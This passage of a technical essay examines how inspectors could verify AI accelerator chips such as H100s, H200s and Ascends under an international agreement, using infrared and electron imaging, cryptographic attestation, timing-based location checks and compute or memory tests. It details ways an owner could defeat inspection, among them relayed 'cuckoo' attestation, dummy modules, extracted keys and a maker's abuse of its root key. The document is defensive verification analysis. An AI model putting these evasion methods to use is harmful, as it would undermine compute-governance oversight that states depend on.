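The most burdensome step is removing the heat sink or the cold plate (a metal block with coolant running through it) once the server is open. The operator also has to clean off the thermal paste, and afterwards apply new paste and test the server. Any of this work can damage a module. If the maker has put a metal lid over the die, somebody would have to prise that off too, which could damage the chip.

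Outlines are also less useful for telling top-end chips apart, because the largest dies are all close to the maximum size that chip-printing machines can expose at once and so tend to look alike. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres and that of its predecessor, the A100, measures 826. If the two have the same proportions, their sides differ by about 0.2 millimetres, which an inspector could detect with callipers but not at a glance. Both packages also have six memory positions, yet the A100 does 16-bit matrix arithmetic at less than a third of the H100's rate.

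Counting memory stacks can also mislead inspectors. The 80-gigabyte H100 uses only five of its six positions, but something fills the sixth, so the H100, the H20 and the H200 all appear to have six stacks. An X-ray might distinguish a blank filler from a working stack, because a working stack contains thousands of tiny vertical copper connections.

External inspection cannot distinguish between products that share a die and differ only in their fuses, as the H100 and H800 appear to. An electron microscope may be able to show which fuses the factory has blown, but the examination would destroy the chip, and the analyst would need the designer to explain what each fuse does.

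### Photographing the die through its back

Silicon blocks visible light but is transparent to infrared beyond a wavelength of about 1,100 nanometres, and an ordinary camera sensor still responds weakly to light just short of that. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer based in Singapore, used this overlap to photograph chips through their backs while they were still attached to circuit boards. He removed the infrared filters from consumer cameras and lit the chips with two small 1,070-nanometre lamps. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the lowest layers of metal wiring and returns to the camera. The signal is about a hundred times weaker than in normal photography, so an exposure takes several seconds. A laboratory instrument for similar work costs roughly a million dollars.

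Huang's sharpest image has pixels 1.13 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, which is about as fine as this light allows. A single logic gate is only about 0.8 micrometres tall even on a chip made with 28-nanometre technology, which is more than a decade old, so the gates blur into a texture. Larger structures are clear enough for an analyst to count the memory blocks and the input and output circuits, and to determine a memory block's size to within a few rows or columns even on a chip made with sub-10-nanometre technology.

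At that resolution, a picture of a whole H100 die would have about 640 million pixels, each covering around 125 transistors. A 24-megapixel camera would need 27 exposures, or perhaps 40 with some overlap, so imaging the die would take minutes. The back of an H100 die faces the heat sink, so the method should work once the heat sink is off. The images should easily distinguish an H100 die from an A100 die, because their layouts differ. Inspectors could then identify a chip's family on site without damaging it.

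Examining a chip on site is an important advantage because the chip doesn't have to be shipped to a laboratory. Couriers would handle it on the way there and back, and Huang warns of "evil courier" attacks. Under an agreement, the inspector would worry about a swap in transit and the owner about theft.

The method cannot rule out small alterations, so Huang proposes combining it with a self-test that the designer builds into the chip. Any circuitry added to fake the right answers would then be large enough to see in infrared. He estimates that a few bits of added state in the test would be enough on a 28-nanometre chip, and that chips made on smaller processes would need more. This seems a good idea for future accelerators, but it would not help with the millions already installed unless their designers built in something similar.

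### Forty changes in four chips

To see individual logic cells, the small standard blocks that designers use to build a chip's circuits, an inspector needs an electron microscope and a chip that its owner can spare. Baker and colleagues used a price of about $30,000 for an H100.

The most useful test of this approach is in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented in 2023. They had the original design files and finished chips from four process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres, with smaller parts in each new generation. The red team made ten changes per chip, adding four cells and replacing six. It made them in the design files because nobody can rewire a finished chip in this way. The blue team then had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in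 Microchips* describes altering the files as a trick, but it is a fair one because it creates the same mismatch between design and chip.

The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip to expose the lowest layer. They took thousands of electron-microscope images, stitched them together and overlaid the design file. Software then checked whether each cell looked like the others with the same name, and whether there were logic cells where the design had only filler.

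Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues later reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) by comparing the positions of the small vertical connections in each cell. The table gives both sets of results.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area examined, square millimetres | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Cells in that area | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
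| Microscope time, hours | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Added cells found (2023) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found (2023) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells (2023) | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found (2026) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells (2026) | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The 2023 team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells, all at 28 nanometres. Added cells caused another 21 false alarms, for a total of 517. That is a tiny share of the 3.4 million cells, but a person has to look at each alarm. Some false alarms came from dirt, because a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. On the three older chips the team found all 30 changes, but with so few trials the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%.

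The reanalysis found every change, including the three that the first team had missed. The result was good except for false alarms at 65 nanometres, where bright flaws in the images looked like connections. The 28-nanometre chip took about a day of computing on a laptop, plus two to four hours of an analyst's time.

The red team had chosen its replacement cells at random. In their 2026 study, Dorschel and colleagues examined how alike cells can be, and found that some pairs do different things but have identical patterns of connections. The 28-nanometre library (the catalogue of cells that a designer draws on) has five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries have one each, and the 65-nanometre library has only near matches. Even a careful inspector working from images like these would accept a chip in which one cell of such a pair had been swapped for the other. The researchers designed,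 but did not manufacture, versions of a small processor in which two or three such swaps disabled the protection of privileged data.

Better microscopes would help only partly, because the cells become more alike as they shrink, and Dorschel and colleagues expect this to continue at newer nodes. Some alterations change only the chemical treatment of the silicon, not the layout. Special imaging can reveal these, but covering a whole die that way would be expensive and difficult. A designer can avoid using the look-alike cells. In the 28-nanometre test this made the chip just 0.013% larger, but only a designer who wants outsiders to be able to check the chip has a reason to do it.

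### From one square millimetre to eight hundred

These test chips are much smaller than an accelerator and use older technology. The H100 is made with a 5-nanometre-class process, and its die is about 850 times as large as the area examined on the 28-nanometre chip. At the same pace, one microscope would need about three and a half years to cover it, and even the improved analysis would raise about 77,000 false alarms at the same rate per square millimetre. Both figures are optimistic, because smaller circuits need finer images. Asadi (2021) shows in *Trojan Scanner*, a university lecture, that imaging time rises steeply with detail. A chip 1.5 millimetres square, made with 130-nanometre technology, takes one second to image in a single coarse picture and almost 31 days at the finest settings.

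Specialised microscopes are faster, and a state could run twenty at once, which would cut the time from years to months. It would still be a research project on a single chip that no longer works. There seems to be no published blind test like the 2023 one on any node below 28 nanometres.

X-ray imaging has reached finer resolutions. Physics Today (2024) reported that Tomas Aidukas of the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and colleagues had imaged a commercial chip from the 7-nanometre generation in three dimensions, at a resolution of 4 nanometres. They used ptychography, which reconstructs an object from the patterns that X-rays make as they scatter off it. In principle the method leaves the chip intact, but it requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, and the data took 40 hours to collect.

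This method again covers too little area. It gathered about 14,000 points a second, so 40 hours gives some two billion points. If each point is a 4-nanometre cube, they make up a block about 5 micrometres on a side. An H100 die has room for more than 30 million such blocks side by side. An upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory cut the 40 hours to one, but imaging the whole die would still take about 3,700 years. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) say in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. So Harack and colleagues still look right in judging that no non-destructive technique can image a whole modern chip.

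A more realistic plan is to examine only the most important part of the die, the block that stores the chip's keys and checks its firmware. This block may well cover only a few square millimetres, which a laboratory could image in days or weeks. The inspector would miss alterations elsewhere on the die, and someone would have to tell the inspector where the block is and what it should look like.

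### Who can supply the reference

Nearly all of these methods require a golden reference for comparison. For silicon, this can be a physical sample (a golden chip) or the design file from which the factory made the chip (a golden layout). An inspector with neither can still try to work out from scratch what the circuits do. Asadi estimates that this takes 50 to 100 samples and months of work, while comparing images takes one sample and a few hours.

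Golden chips are the easier kind of reference to get. A Chinese inspector in Texas could bring an H800 that a Chinese company bought legally in 2023, since it has the same die as the H100s in the hall. An American inspector of Huawei Ascends could try to buy some in a third country, but she couldn't be sure that Huawei exports the same version it makes for its own government. Honest makers also revise their dies without announcing it, so a chip that differs from the reference may be from a later batch. Huang would like shared databases of what chips should look like, and these would help most if inspectors filled them before anyone had a reason to cheat.

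Where no reference exists, SAE's X-ray standard has laboratories compare the parts with one another to find any that differ. This is a reasonable way to catch a few dummies or substitutes in a large hall, but it fails if the owner has altered every chip in the same way.

A golden layout is more informative but much harder to obtain. The designer and the foundry that manufactures the chip both have it. Nvidia's foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, which China is unlikely to accept as a neutral source. The designer has good reasons to refuse to share it. Anyone with the complete files could copy the chip or search it for weaknesses. The files also usually contain blocks that belong to other companies and cells that belong to the foundry, both under confidentiality agreements, and export law may forbid sending the files abroad. Even Puschner and colleagues, who worked with research chips on old nodes,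 published only reduced design files with anonymized cell libraries.

To look for replaced cells, the 2023 software needed little more from those reduced files than the name and position of every cell, because it compared each cell with others of the same name and not with a drawing. As a compromise, a designer could therefore hand over a map of the cells with code names in place of real ones. The map would still reveal a good deal about the design, and it wouldn't help detect changes to the wiring above the cells. The two sides could also run the comparison in a closed room and release only the list of mismatches, but the inspector would then have to trust the software in the room.

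These methods don't help if the designer is cheating. Both Puschner and colleagues and Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design is honest and that somebody changed it on the way to the foundry or inside it. An American inspector examining Ascends can't rely on that assumption, because if Huawei had drawn a hidden function into the layout, the chip would still match its design file. As with firmware signatures, an H100 in Shanghai is an easier case, because the inspected country didn't design it.

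## Cryptographic proof of identity and firmware

An accelerator can identify itself with a secret key that its maker put into the silicon. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip sends back a signed reply, and she checks the signature on her own laptop. This reply, called an attestation, states the chip's identity and the firmware it has loaded. It passes through the owner's driver and host computer, just as a serial number does, but any change the owner makes to it invalidates the signature. The check is quick and doesn't require damaging the chip or removing a heat sink.

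The signature works like the one on Nvidia's firmware, except that the chip signs with its own secret key and the inspector checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the signer had the secret key, but the inspector still needs to know whose key it is. For that she uses a certificate, a short file that contains a public key and a description of its owner, signed by someone else. That signer may have a certificate signed by another, and so on up to a root certificate, which its owner signs itself and which the inspector has to take on trust.

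### One attestation from start to finish

Nvidia introduced attestation for its accelerators with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It built the system for confidential computing, in which a cloud customer runs encrypted work on a machine that the cloud company owns. The customer's problem is similar to an inspector's, since both have to trust a chip in somebody else's building. Nvidia publishes only an outline of how the system works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the details on a server with eight H100s by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing it with the company's patents.

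The factory burns a different secret number, the device identity key, into fuses on each chip's die. As far as Gu and colleagues could establish, only one small security processor on the die can read the key, so the owner's software can request a signature but never sees the key. This makes the key hard to copy once the chip has left the factory. Nobody outside the factory can tell whether it kept a copy.

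When the chip starts, permanent code on the die loads the first piece of replaceable firmware and checks Nvidia's signature on it. The chip computes a hash of that firmware, a short number that changes completely if the firmware changes even slightly. It then combines the hash with the fused secret to produce a second key pair, the attestation key, which it will use to sign its report. Altered start-up firmware would produce a different attestation key, so it could not sign with the genuine version's key.

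The inspector's checking software, the verifier, now collects five certificates that connect the attestation key to Nvidia.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Whose key signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The accelerator | The chip's own device identity key |
| Device identity | The accelerator | Nvidia's provisioner key |
| Provisioner | Nvidia's driver, on the host | Nvidia's model key |
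| Model | Nvidia's driver, on the host | Nvidia's root key |
| Root | The verifier's own copy | Nvidia's root key |

The verifier discards the root certificate that the driver supplies, because the driver runs on the owner's computer and the owner could fabricate an entire chain of certificates with consistent signatures. If the chain is valid when checked against the verifier's own copy of the root, the inspector knows that Nvidia issued this identity to one of its chips. She doesn't yet know which product the chip is, because the model certificate appears to cover a die design, and the H100 and H800 share the same die design.

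The verifier also checks an Nvidia server to see whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, as it might after a theft of keys. This protects the inspector only against thefts that Nvidia knows about and has acted on. Nvidia also learns from the request which chip somebody is checking, and when. The owner of a data center in Shanghai might reasonably object to a company in California having that record.

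Next the verifier requests the report itself and sends a fresh, random 32-byte number, called the challenge, with the request. The chip includes the challenge in what it signs, so an owner can't save one good report and replay it at every later inspection. The signature shows that somebody or something with the key signed after the verifier sent the challenge, but it doesn't show where the signing took place.

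The report contains 64 records. Each holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and a separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the start-up firmware. The verifier can't interpret the hashes alone, so it downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions, checks their signature through another certificate chain, and compares them with the records, failing the chip if there is any mismatch.

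These reference values are a numerical golden reference. They are far easier to get than the golden layout of a die, because Nvidia offers them for download and they reveal almost nothing about the design. But a match shows only that the firmware is a version Nvidia released, not what that version does.

Nvidia's published verifier uses product codes in the report, as well as version numbers, to choose the reference values, which suggests that a match can distinguish an H100 from an H800. However, Nvidia does not appear to have published what each of the 64 records covers, so an inspector can't confirm that the chip measures the H800's slower link.

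Some genuine chips will fail the check, for instance because a technician installed new firmware before its reference values were published. The two sides could prevent most of these false rejections by agreeing on a short list of permitted firmware versions before the visit.

The owner may also have to interrupt its work. Gu and colleagues studied attestation in the H100's confidential mode, which takes effect only after the chip resets. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much the mode slows the newer B200. A well-configured server lost about 1–3% of its throughput when running models, but 10–13% when training one across eight chips. An owner that mainly trains models would have a commercial reason to leave the mode off between inspections.

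### What a valid report leaves out

Attestation's largest gap is that it can miss physical changes, because a report covers only what the chip can measure about itself. All 64 hashes can stay the same even if somebody adds a component to the module's circuit board or alters the chip's circuits before the foundry makes the die. Attestation is therefore strong evidence of a chip's identity and good evidence about its firmware, but inspectors still have to examine the hardware itself to check for physical changes.

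The attestation report describes the firmware as it was when the chip loaded it, so someone who later exploits a flaw in that firmware may not change any of the hashes. But attestation is easy to repeat, unlike examination under a microscope. An agreement could require a new report from every chip every day, so that an owner who installed different firmware after the inspector left would go undetected for a day at most.

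All of this assumes that the key stays inside the chip. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) showed that physical access to a server can undermine attestation, and the processor makers Intel and AMD don't design their products to resist such attacks. Nvidia similarly excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the accelerator's package, which Gu and colleagues describe as difficult and likely to ruin the chip. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, companies don't typically design such features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. Under a treaty, the inspected side may be such an attacker, and it can sacrifice some chips.

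Anyone who extracts a chip's key can use any computer to sign any report, including one that lists perfect firmware. How much an owner gains depends largely on whether the chip survives extraction. If the chip is destroyed, the owner can put a convincing dummy in its slot but has no working accelerator to divert elsewhere. Each chip has its own key, so diverting 1,000 accelerators this way requires 1,000 successful extractions. A single stolen key is more useful for hiding one altered chip, which could then pass under a clean identity.

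Theft of the provisioner key from Nvidia itself would be worse, because the thief could create any number of new identities with valid certificates. An inspector could still detect them because they would not be on the list made at enrolment, when each chip's identity was recorded and known to be genuine.

### Accelerators from other makers

AMD documents attestation well for its server processors. Each processor has its own key, which a chain of three certificates links to AMD's root key. This can help an inspector authenticate the host computer. A cloud customer who uses confidential computing checks two reports, one from the host processor and one from the accelerator, and so has to trust two companies if Intel or AMD made the processor and Nvidia made the accelerator. There seems to be no public account of attestation for AMD's own accelerators as detailed as the one Gu and colleagues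 give for the H100.

Google has a hardware-based system for remotely verifying that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, according to CNAS. The system is meant to protect Google from outsiders. Google designs the TPU, runs most of the data centers that contain TPUs, and holds the keys, so an inspector who relied on the system would have to trust Google about its own hardware.

Huawei's accelerators are the most important for an American inspector to authenticate, but they are also the least documented. There seems to be no public description of an Ascend's device key or certificate chain that could support an inspection procedure. Any agreement covering Ascends would probably have to require Huawei to provide such a description. Older Nvidia accelerators are also a problem, because the A100 and its predecessors came out before the company had its system for proving identity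 and firmware.

### A genuine chip in another building

Suppose a slot in the declared hall holds a dummy with a small computer inside, while the H100 that belongs there is running in another city. When the inspector sends her challenge to the slot, the dummy forwards it over the network to the real H100, which signs it. The dummy then returns the signed reply. The inspector accepts the dummy as an H100 because the key is genuine, the certificates are valid, the random number is fresh and the firmware matches.

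The security researcher Bryan Parno described this problem in 2008 and named it the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. In his version, malicious software on a person's computer forwards their questions to a genuine security chip in a machine the attacker controls. Improving the signature doesn't prevent the attack, because the signature comes from a genuine chip.

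A relay still doesn't let an owner claim chips that don't exist. Every identity needs either a real chip somewhere or a stolen key, and one chip can't sign for another. If an inspector receives signatures from 36,000 different identities, 36,000 chips very probably exist. She could learn this from her own office, and it may be nearly enough for an agreement that only limits the total number of chips. But she needs to know where the chips are if the agreement requires them to stay in declared places, or requires somebody to monitor what they compute.

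### How near a timed answer places a chip

A signal can't travel faster than light, so the time an answer takes puts a limit on how far away the chip can be. Let T be the time between sending the challenge and receiving the answer, and t the time that the chip itself needs to produce it. The signal spends the rest of the time, T − t, going out and back, which is twice the distance to the chip. If c is the speed of light, the chip can be no farther away than

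r = c(T − t)/2

An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but can make it look nearer only if the inspector has overestimated the signing time t. She should therefore set t to the shortest time in which any such chip could sign. If the measured time exceeds t by one microsecond (a millionth of a second), the chip could be up to 150 metres away, and if it exceeds t by one millisecond, up to 150 kilometres. To place a chip within one metre, she would have to cut this excess to about 7 nanoseconds.

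Timing alone cannot show that a chip is in a particular rack, because signing is far too slow and irregular. A dummy in the rack could relay the inspector's request to a real chip in another hall on the same campus, one kilometre away by optical fibre. Light in fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the round trip adds only ten microseconds. If a report takes a few milliseconds to produce, a variation of even 1% in that time is enough to hide the delay.

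In 1993, Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a protocol that avoids timing the slow signature. The two devices first exchange a rapid series of single bits, each of which needs almost no computing, and the inspector times only this exchange. The device under test signs a record of the exchange afterwards. An accelerator would need special circuits for this, and today's do not appear to have them.

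Timing is more useful for telling countries apart. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how trusted servers in known places could challenge a chip and time its reply. This can locate the chip to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method and how near the servers are. Much of the error comes from the indirect routes that internet traffic takes. In one example, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 kilometres, though the cities are only about 7,500 kilometres apart. To be safe, a regulator could assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no owner can beat, but IAPS found that chips that are where their owners say they are might then fail to prove it more than half the time.

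IAPS estimated that a software system of this kind would cost under $1 million for several years. That looks low. In 2025, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Both sums are tiny compared with the value of the chips.

### Nvidia's monitoring software and the Chip Security Act

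Nvidia already runs a service, Fleet Intelligence, that includes remote attestation. Nvidia described it as optional in December 2025, but said on November 30, 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) to use the software. More than 100,000 accelerators already use it, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). A program on the host computer sends data to Nvidia, whose service checks the attestation reports daily or on demand and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia supports this check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. H100s and H200s can be in the system but don't get the check, even though Gu and colleagues obtained attestation reports from H100s.

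EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the service estimates location partly from communication delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. This may be enough to show that a chip declared in Malaysia is not in China, but it can't show that the chip is in the declared building. Martin reported that Nvidia would also keep visiting customers' sites.

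The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips exported from the country. On December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. It was not yet law the next day. The draft would accept site inspections, timed signals or "company attestations", which are written assurances, not cryptographic proofs. The US semiconductor industry association has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's people told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

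### Tying the answer to the module in the room

An inspector standing next to the server can prevent it from relaying her challenge to another chip. She has the operator unplug every data cable and produces the challenge only after the last one is out. A typical server with eight H100s has around ten network connections, including the management controller's. She would also have to rule out a hidden radio link, either with a detector or by covering the server with a metal-mesh tent.

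Working offline makes the exchange slower but not much harder. The inspector can bring the reference values and the files for the certificate check with her, and check for revocation online that evening. The owner would probably refuse to let her plug in her own computer, but she doesn't need to, because the owner's technician can type in the 32-byte challenge as 64 hexadecimal characters. The report is a few kilobytes of hashes and certificates. It contains none of the customer's data, and the owner can read it before handing it over.

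This shows that the key is somewhere inside the server. To show that it is inside a particular module, the inspector could have the technician take the module out and connect it directly to a separate test machine, which also removes the owner's host computer from the exchange. However, the test machine would need a special baseboard because the H100's server module doesn't fit an ordinary slot, and technicians sometimes damage modules when they move them. The owner would also ask who built the test machine, as with any tool that one side supplies. It seems reasonable to reserve this test for a few modules that look suspicious.

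An inspector who tests whole servers may need to test many more accelerators. If 1% of the accelerators in a large hall are dummies, she needs about 300 individually chosen modules for a 95% chance of finding one, as before. Thirty-eight servers hold 304 modules, but if the owner has put all the dummies in the same few servers, testing 38 servers gives her only a 32% chance (1 − 0.99³⁸). For a 95% chance, she would need to test about 300 servers, which means unplugging about 3,000 cables.

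If the inspector works through the hall over several days, the owner could also bring diverted chips back just before she reaches their slots and remove them afterwards. She can prevent this by challenging all the units at once. To pass, the owner would then have to comply by having every listed chip in place at the same time.

For a full count, it may be easier to isolate the whole hall than each server. The inspectors would leave the internal network running, block the few routes by which data leaves the building, and send every accelerator its own challenge. If they received responses from 10,000 different identities, 10,000 chips would be inside. This would take perhaps an hour of the hall's working time. The main weakness is that the owner built the hall and could have hidden a cable that lets chips elsewhere respond. Testing a disconnected sample of servers, chosen by the inspectors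 on the spot, would be a good check on the result.

None of these measures help against an extracted key, because a dummy device that holds one can produce valid signatures with every cable disconnected, though it still can't do an accelerator's arithmetic.

### A root key that belongs to one side

As with signed firmware, an inspector can trust a certificate much less when the key belongs to a company on the inspected side. If Nvidia cooperated with the US government, it could certify identities for chips that don't exist, or sign special firmware and publish matching reference values, and a Chinese inspector in Texas would see the chips pass every step. Attestation therefore works better on exported chips than on chips a country makes for itself, which are likely to be the ones its rival worries about most.

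The holder of the root key can also make genuine chips fail authentication. Nvidia, for example, could revoke the certificates of H100s in a Shanghai data center on the morning of an inspection. An agreement would need a rule that a revocation is grounds for further investigation, not proof of a violation.

In 2025 the Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, as Transformer reported, and the company denied that they contain kill switches. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," it wrote, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The denial may well be true, but a Chinese inspector has no way to check it.

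Both sides could enrol chips jointly by recording each chip's device certificate when they were satisfied that the chip was real. At later visits the inspector would look for the same key, so a certificate that the maker issued afterwards would fail this check. Both sides could also save every set of reference values on the day the maker released it, so that the maker couldn't quietly issue a special set for one site. Neither measure helps if the factory kept copies of the device keys. A chip could generate its own key instead, but the inspector would have to trust the maker's account of how it did so.

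The two sides could instead add a root of trust that neither controls alone. They might jointly design a small security chip, supervise its manufacture together, and attach one to every module. The chip would prove only its own identity, not the accelerator's, so it would need a seal that shows whether anyone has separated the two. Inspectors could also use a physical fingerprint instead of keys. The fingerprint comes from random differences between chips and does not depend on the maker's honesty.

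Establishing what the firmware does is harder, because most of Nvidia's security firmware is closed-source. When Gu and colleagues put an H100 into confidential mode and read its roughly 4.2 million control fields from the host, 1,042 still returned values other than zero or an error. They could not tell what all of these fields were for, and they asked Nvidia to explain why it left them exposed. A government that wanted to rule out a hidden function would have to read the source code and confirm that it produces the firmware in the chips. Britain tried something similar with Huawei's telephone network equipment, at a centre in Banbury that opened in 2010. Huawei let reviewers read the code, but in 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that the reviewers could not confirm that the equipment ran the same code.

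## Tests of speed, memory and arithmetic

An inspector can expose a dummy that signs with a stolen key, or a weak chip declared as a strong one, by giving it a large calculation, timing it on her own clock and checking the answer. She doesn't have to trust the firmware, the driver or the host computer, because they can delay or corrupt an answer but can't make the chip faster.

The calculation has to be new each time, or the owner could work it out in advance. It should also be much easier to check than to do, since the inspector may have only a laptop. The chip has to work without help, because a faster chip elsewhere could supply the answer over a network, as with a relayed attestation. The inspector would therefore again have the cables unplugged first.

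### Timing a matrix product

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, which is 70.4 trillion for n = 32,768. The H200's peak rate for 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion operations a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, so it needs at least 71 milliseconds for this multiplication. Tom's Hardware gives 148 trillion for the H20, which therefore needs about 475 milliseconds.

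Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion operations a second for the H200, which assumes a mode that skips zeros in the data. Lenovo Press lists the rates with and without this mode. An inspector who used Nvidia's figure would expect an answer in 36 milliseconds and would fail every genuine H200.

Chips also run below their peak speed, especially when they are hot or the operator has limited their power. The gap in speed between the H200 and the H20 is large enough for the time limit to allow for this. With a limit of 150 milliseconds, an H200 running at half its peak would pass, while an H20 would take three times as long as allowed.

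The inspector could time this test with a wristwatch. If the chip has to compute 1,000 products, each starting from the result of the last, an H200 takes at least 71 seconds and an H20 nearly eight minutes. The owner's technician could type in the starting number and read out a hash of the final result.

The inspector can check a single matrix product without repeating it by using a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. If the chip returns C as the product of A and B, she picks a random column of zeros and ones, r, and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr. A wrong C passes each round at most half the time, so after 20 rounds the chance of accepting one is below one in a million. The 20 rounds take about 1/550 of the work of computing the product. Small rounding differences complicate the comparison, so she needs either a tolerance or whole-number arithmetic. For the chain of 1,000, where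 she has only the hash, she could run the same chain on her own H200 and compare the hashes.

The eight H20s in a server have a combined peak of 1,184 trillion operations a second, which is higher than the peak of one H200. The inspector should therefore test all eight at once, giving each a different problem.

### Four probes from a study of chip usage

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) built four tests of this general kind to find out whether timing could reveal that an accelerator was busy with other work. They call their measurements "heuristic indicators of usage" and don't claim a proof that would hold against a determined adversary.

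| Probe | Task | Tested on | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Guess inputs until a hash falls below a target | T4 | Times vary widely, in the pattern that theory predicts |
| Delay function | Square a large number about a million times in a row | T4 | Times vary little and grow steadily with the number of steps |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply 32,768-square matrices until a hash of the product falls below a target | H100 | Times vary widely; heavy AI work slows the chip most |
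| Memory residency | Hash data scattered through 60 gigabytes | H100 | Over 350 milliseconds longer if the data sit outside the chip's own memory |

The T4 is a small Nvidia accelerator from 2018, so half of these results come from a chip that an inspector would rarely see at a large AI site.

The time a chip takes to solve a hash puzzle varies randomly. If each guess succeeds with probability p and the chip makes R guesses a second, the average time is 1/(Rp) seconds, but a single puzzle can easily take a tenth of that or three times as long. The inspector therefore has to add up the times for many puzzles. Monfared and colleagues suggest at least 20, and give a formula for the longest total time a chip may take. With 20 puzzles and a 5% rate of false rejects, that limit is 39% above the expected total, and a chip with half the required speed would still pass about 7% of the time.

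Hash puzzles are also a poor way to tell an H20 from an H200. The puzzles in the study need a megabyte of memory for each parallel guess, so solving them depends heavily on memory speed, and the H20's memory is 83% as fast as the H200's. If memory speed alone determines how fast a chip solves the puzzles, the inspector would need more than 300 of them to have only a 5% chance of mistaking an H20 for an H200, and the same chance of the reverse.

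A delay function takes luck out of the test. The chip starts with a number g and squares it T times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number N:

y = g^(2^T) mod N

Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processing units can't speed up a single chain. The chip supplies a short proof that lets the inspector check y quickly. An inspector can't learn much about a chip's size from one chain, since an ordinary server processor could probably compute it just as fast. But the researchers ran up to 256 chains at once, and varied the number to find where the T4 ran out of capacity. An H20 has 78 processing units switched on and an H200 has 132, so the H20 should reach that point with about 59% as many chains.

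Matrix multiplication is the best of the four for establishing a chip's type, because it uses the circuits that do most AI work and that differ most between the H20 and the H200. The study made it part of a puzzle, so the result again depended on luck. An inspector would do better to time a plain matrix multiplication.

Other work on the chip slowed all the probes. On the T4, a language model using 9 gigabytes delayed the hash puzzles more than one using 2. The researchers were looking for this effect, but it could cause false rejects in an inspection, because a genuine H200 busy with a customer's job may look like a weaker chip. The owner would first have to clear other work from the chip for a few minutes.

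The researchers also measured how the probes affected ten minutes of normal work. The three arithmetic probes ran continuously, noticeably increased power use and slowed the language models. The memory probe ran at random intervals of up to two minutes and had almost no effect on speed or power, but it occupied 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

Monfared and colleagues didn't measure false accepts or false rejects, or swap one accelerator for another to see whether the swap would be detected. They leave pass thresholds to future work, so an inspector would have to run trials on many genuine chips before she could fail a chip on this evidence.

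### Filling the memory

A test of arithmetic speed can't distinguish an H100 from an H200, but a test of memory size can, because the H100 has 80 gigabytes and the H200 has 141. The inspector fills the declared amount of memory with random data, then has the chip read all of it and return a hash of the data and a fresh number.

An H200 reads its own memory at up to 4.8 terabytes a second, so reading all 141 gigabytes takes about 29 milliseconds. If the data were in the host computer's memory instead, they would have to cross the PCI Express link. Lenovo Press lists the link's speed as 128 gigabytes a second, but that counts both directions, so the H200 can receive only 64 gigabytes a second. Reading all the data over the link would take 2.2 seconds, about 75 times as long.

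A smaller chip could keep some of the data in its own memory, and would need the link only for the rest.

| Chip | Own memory, gigabytes | Data held elsewhere, gigabytes | Shortest time to read 141 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 141 | 0 | 29 milliseconds |
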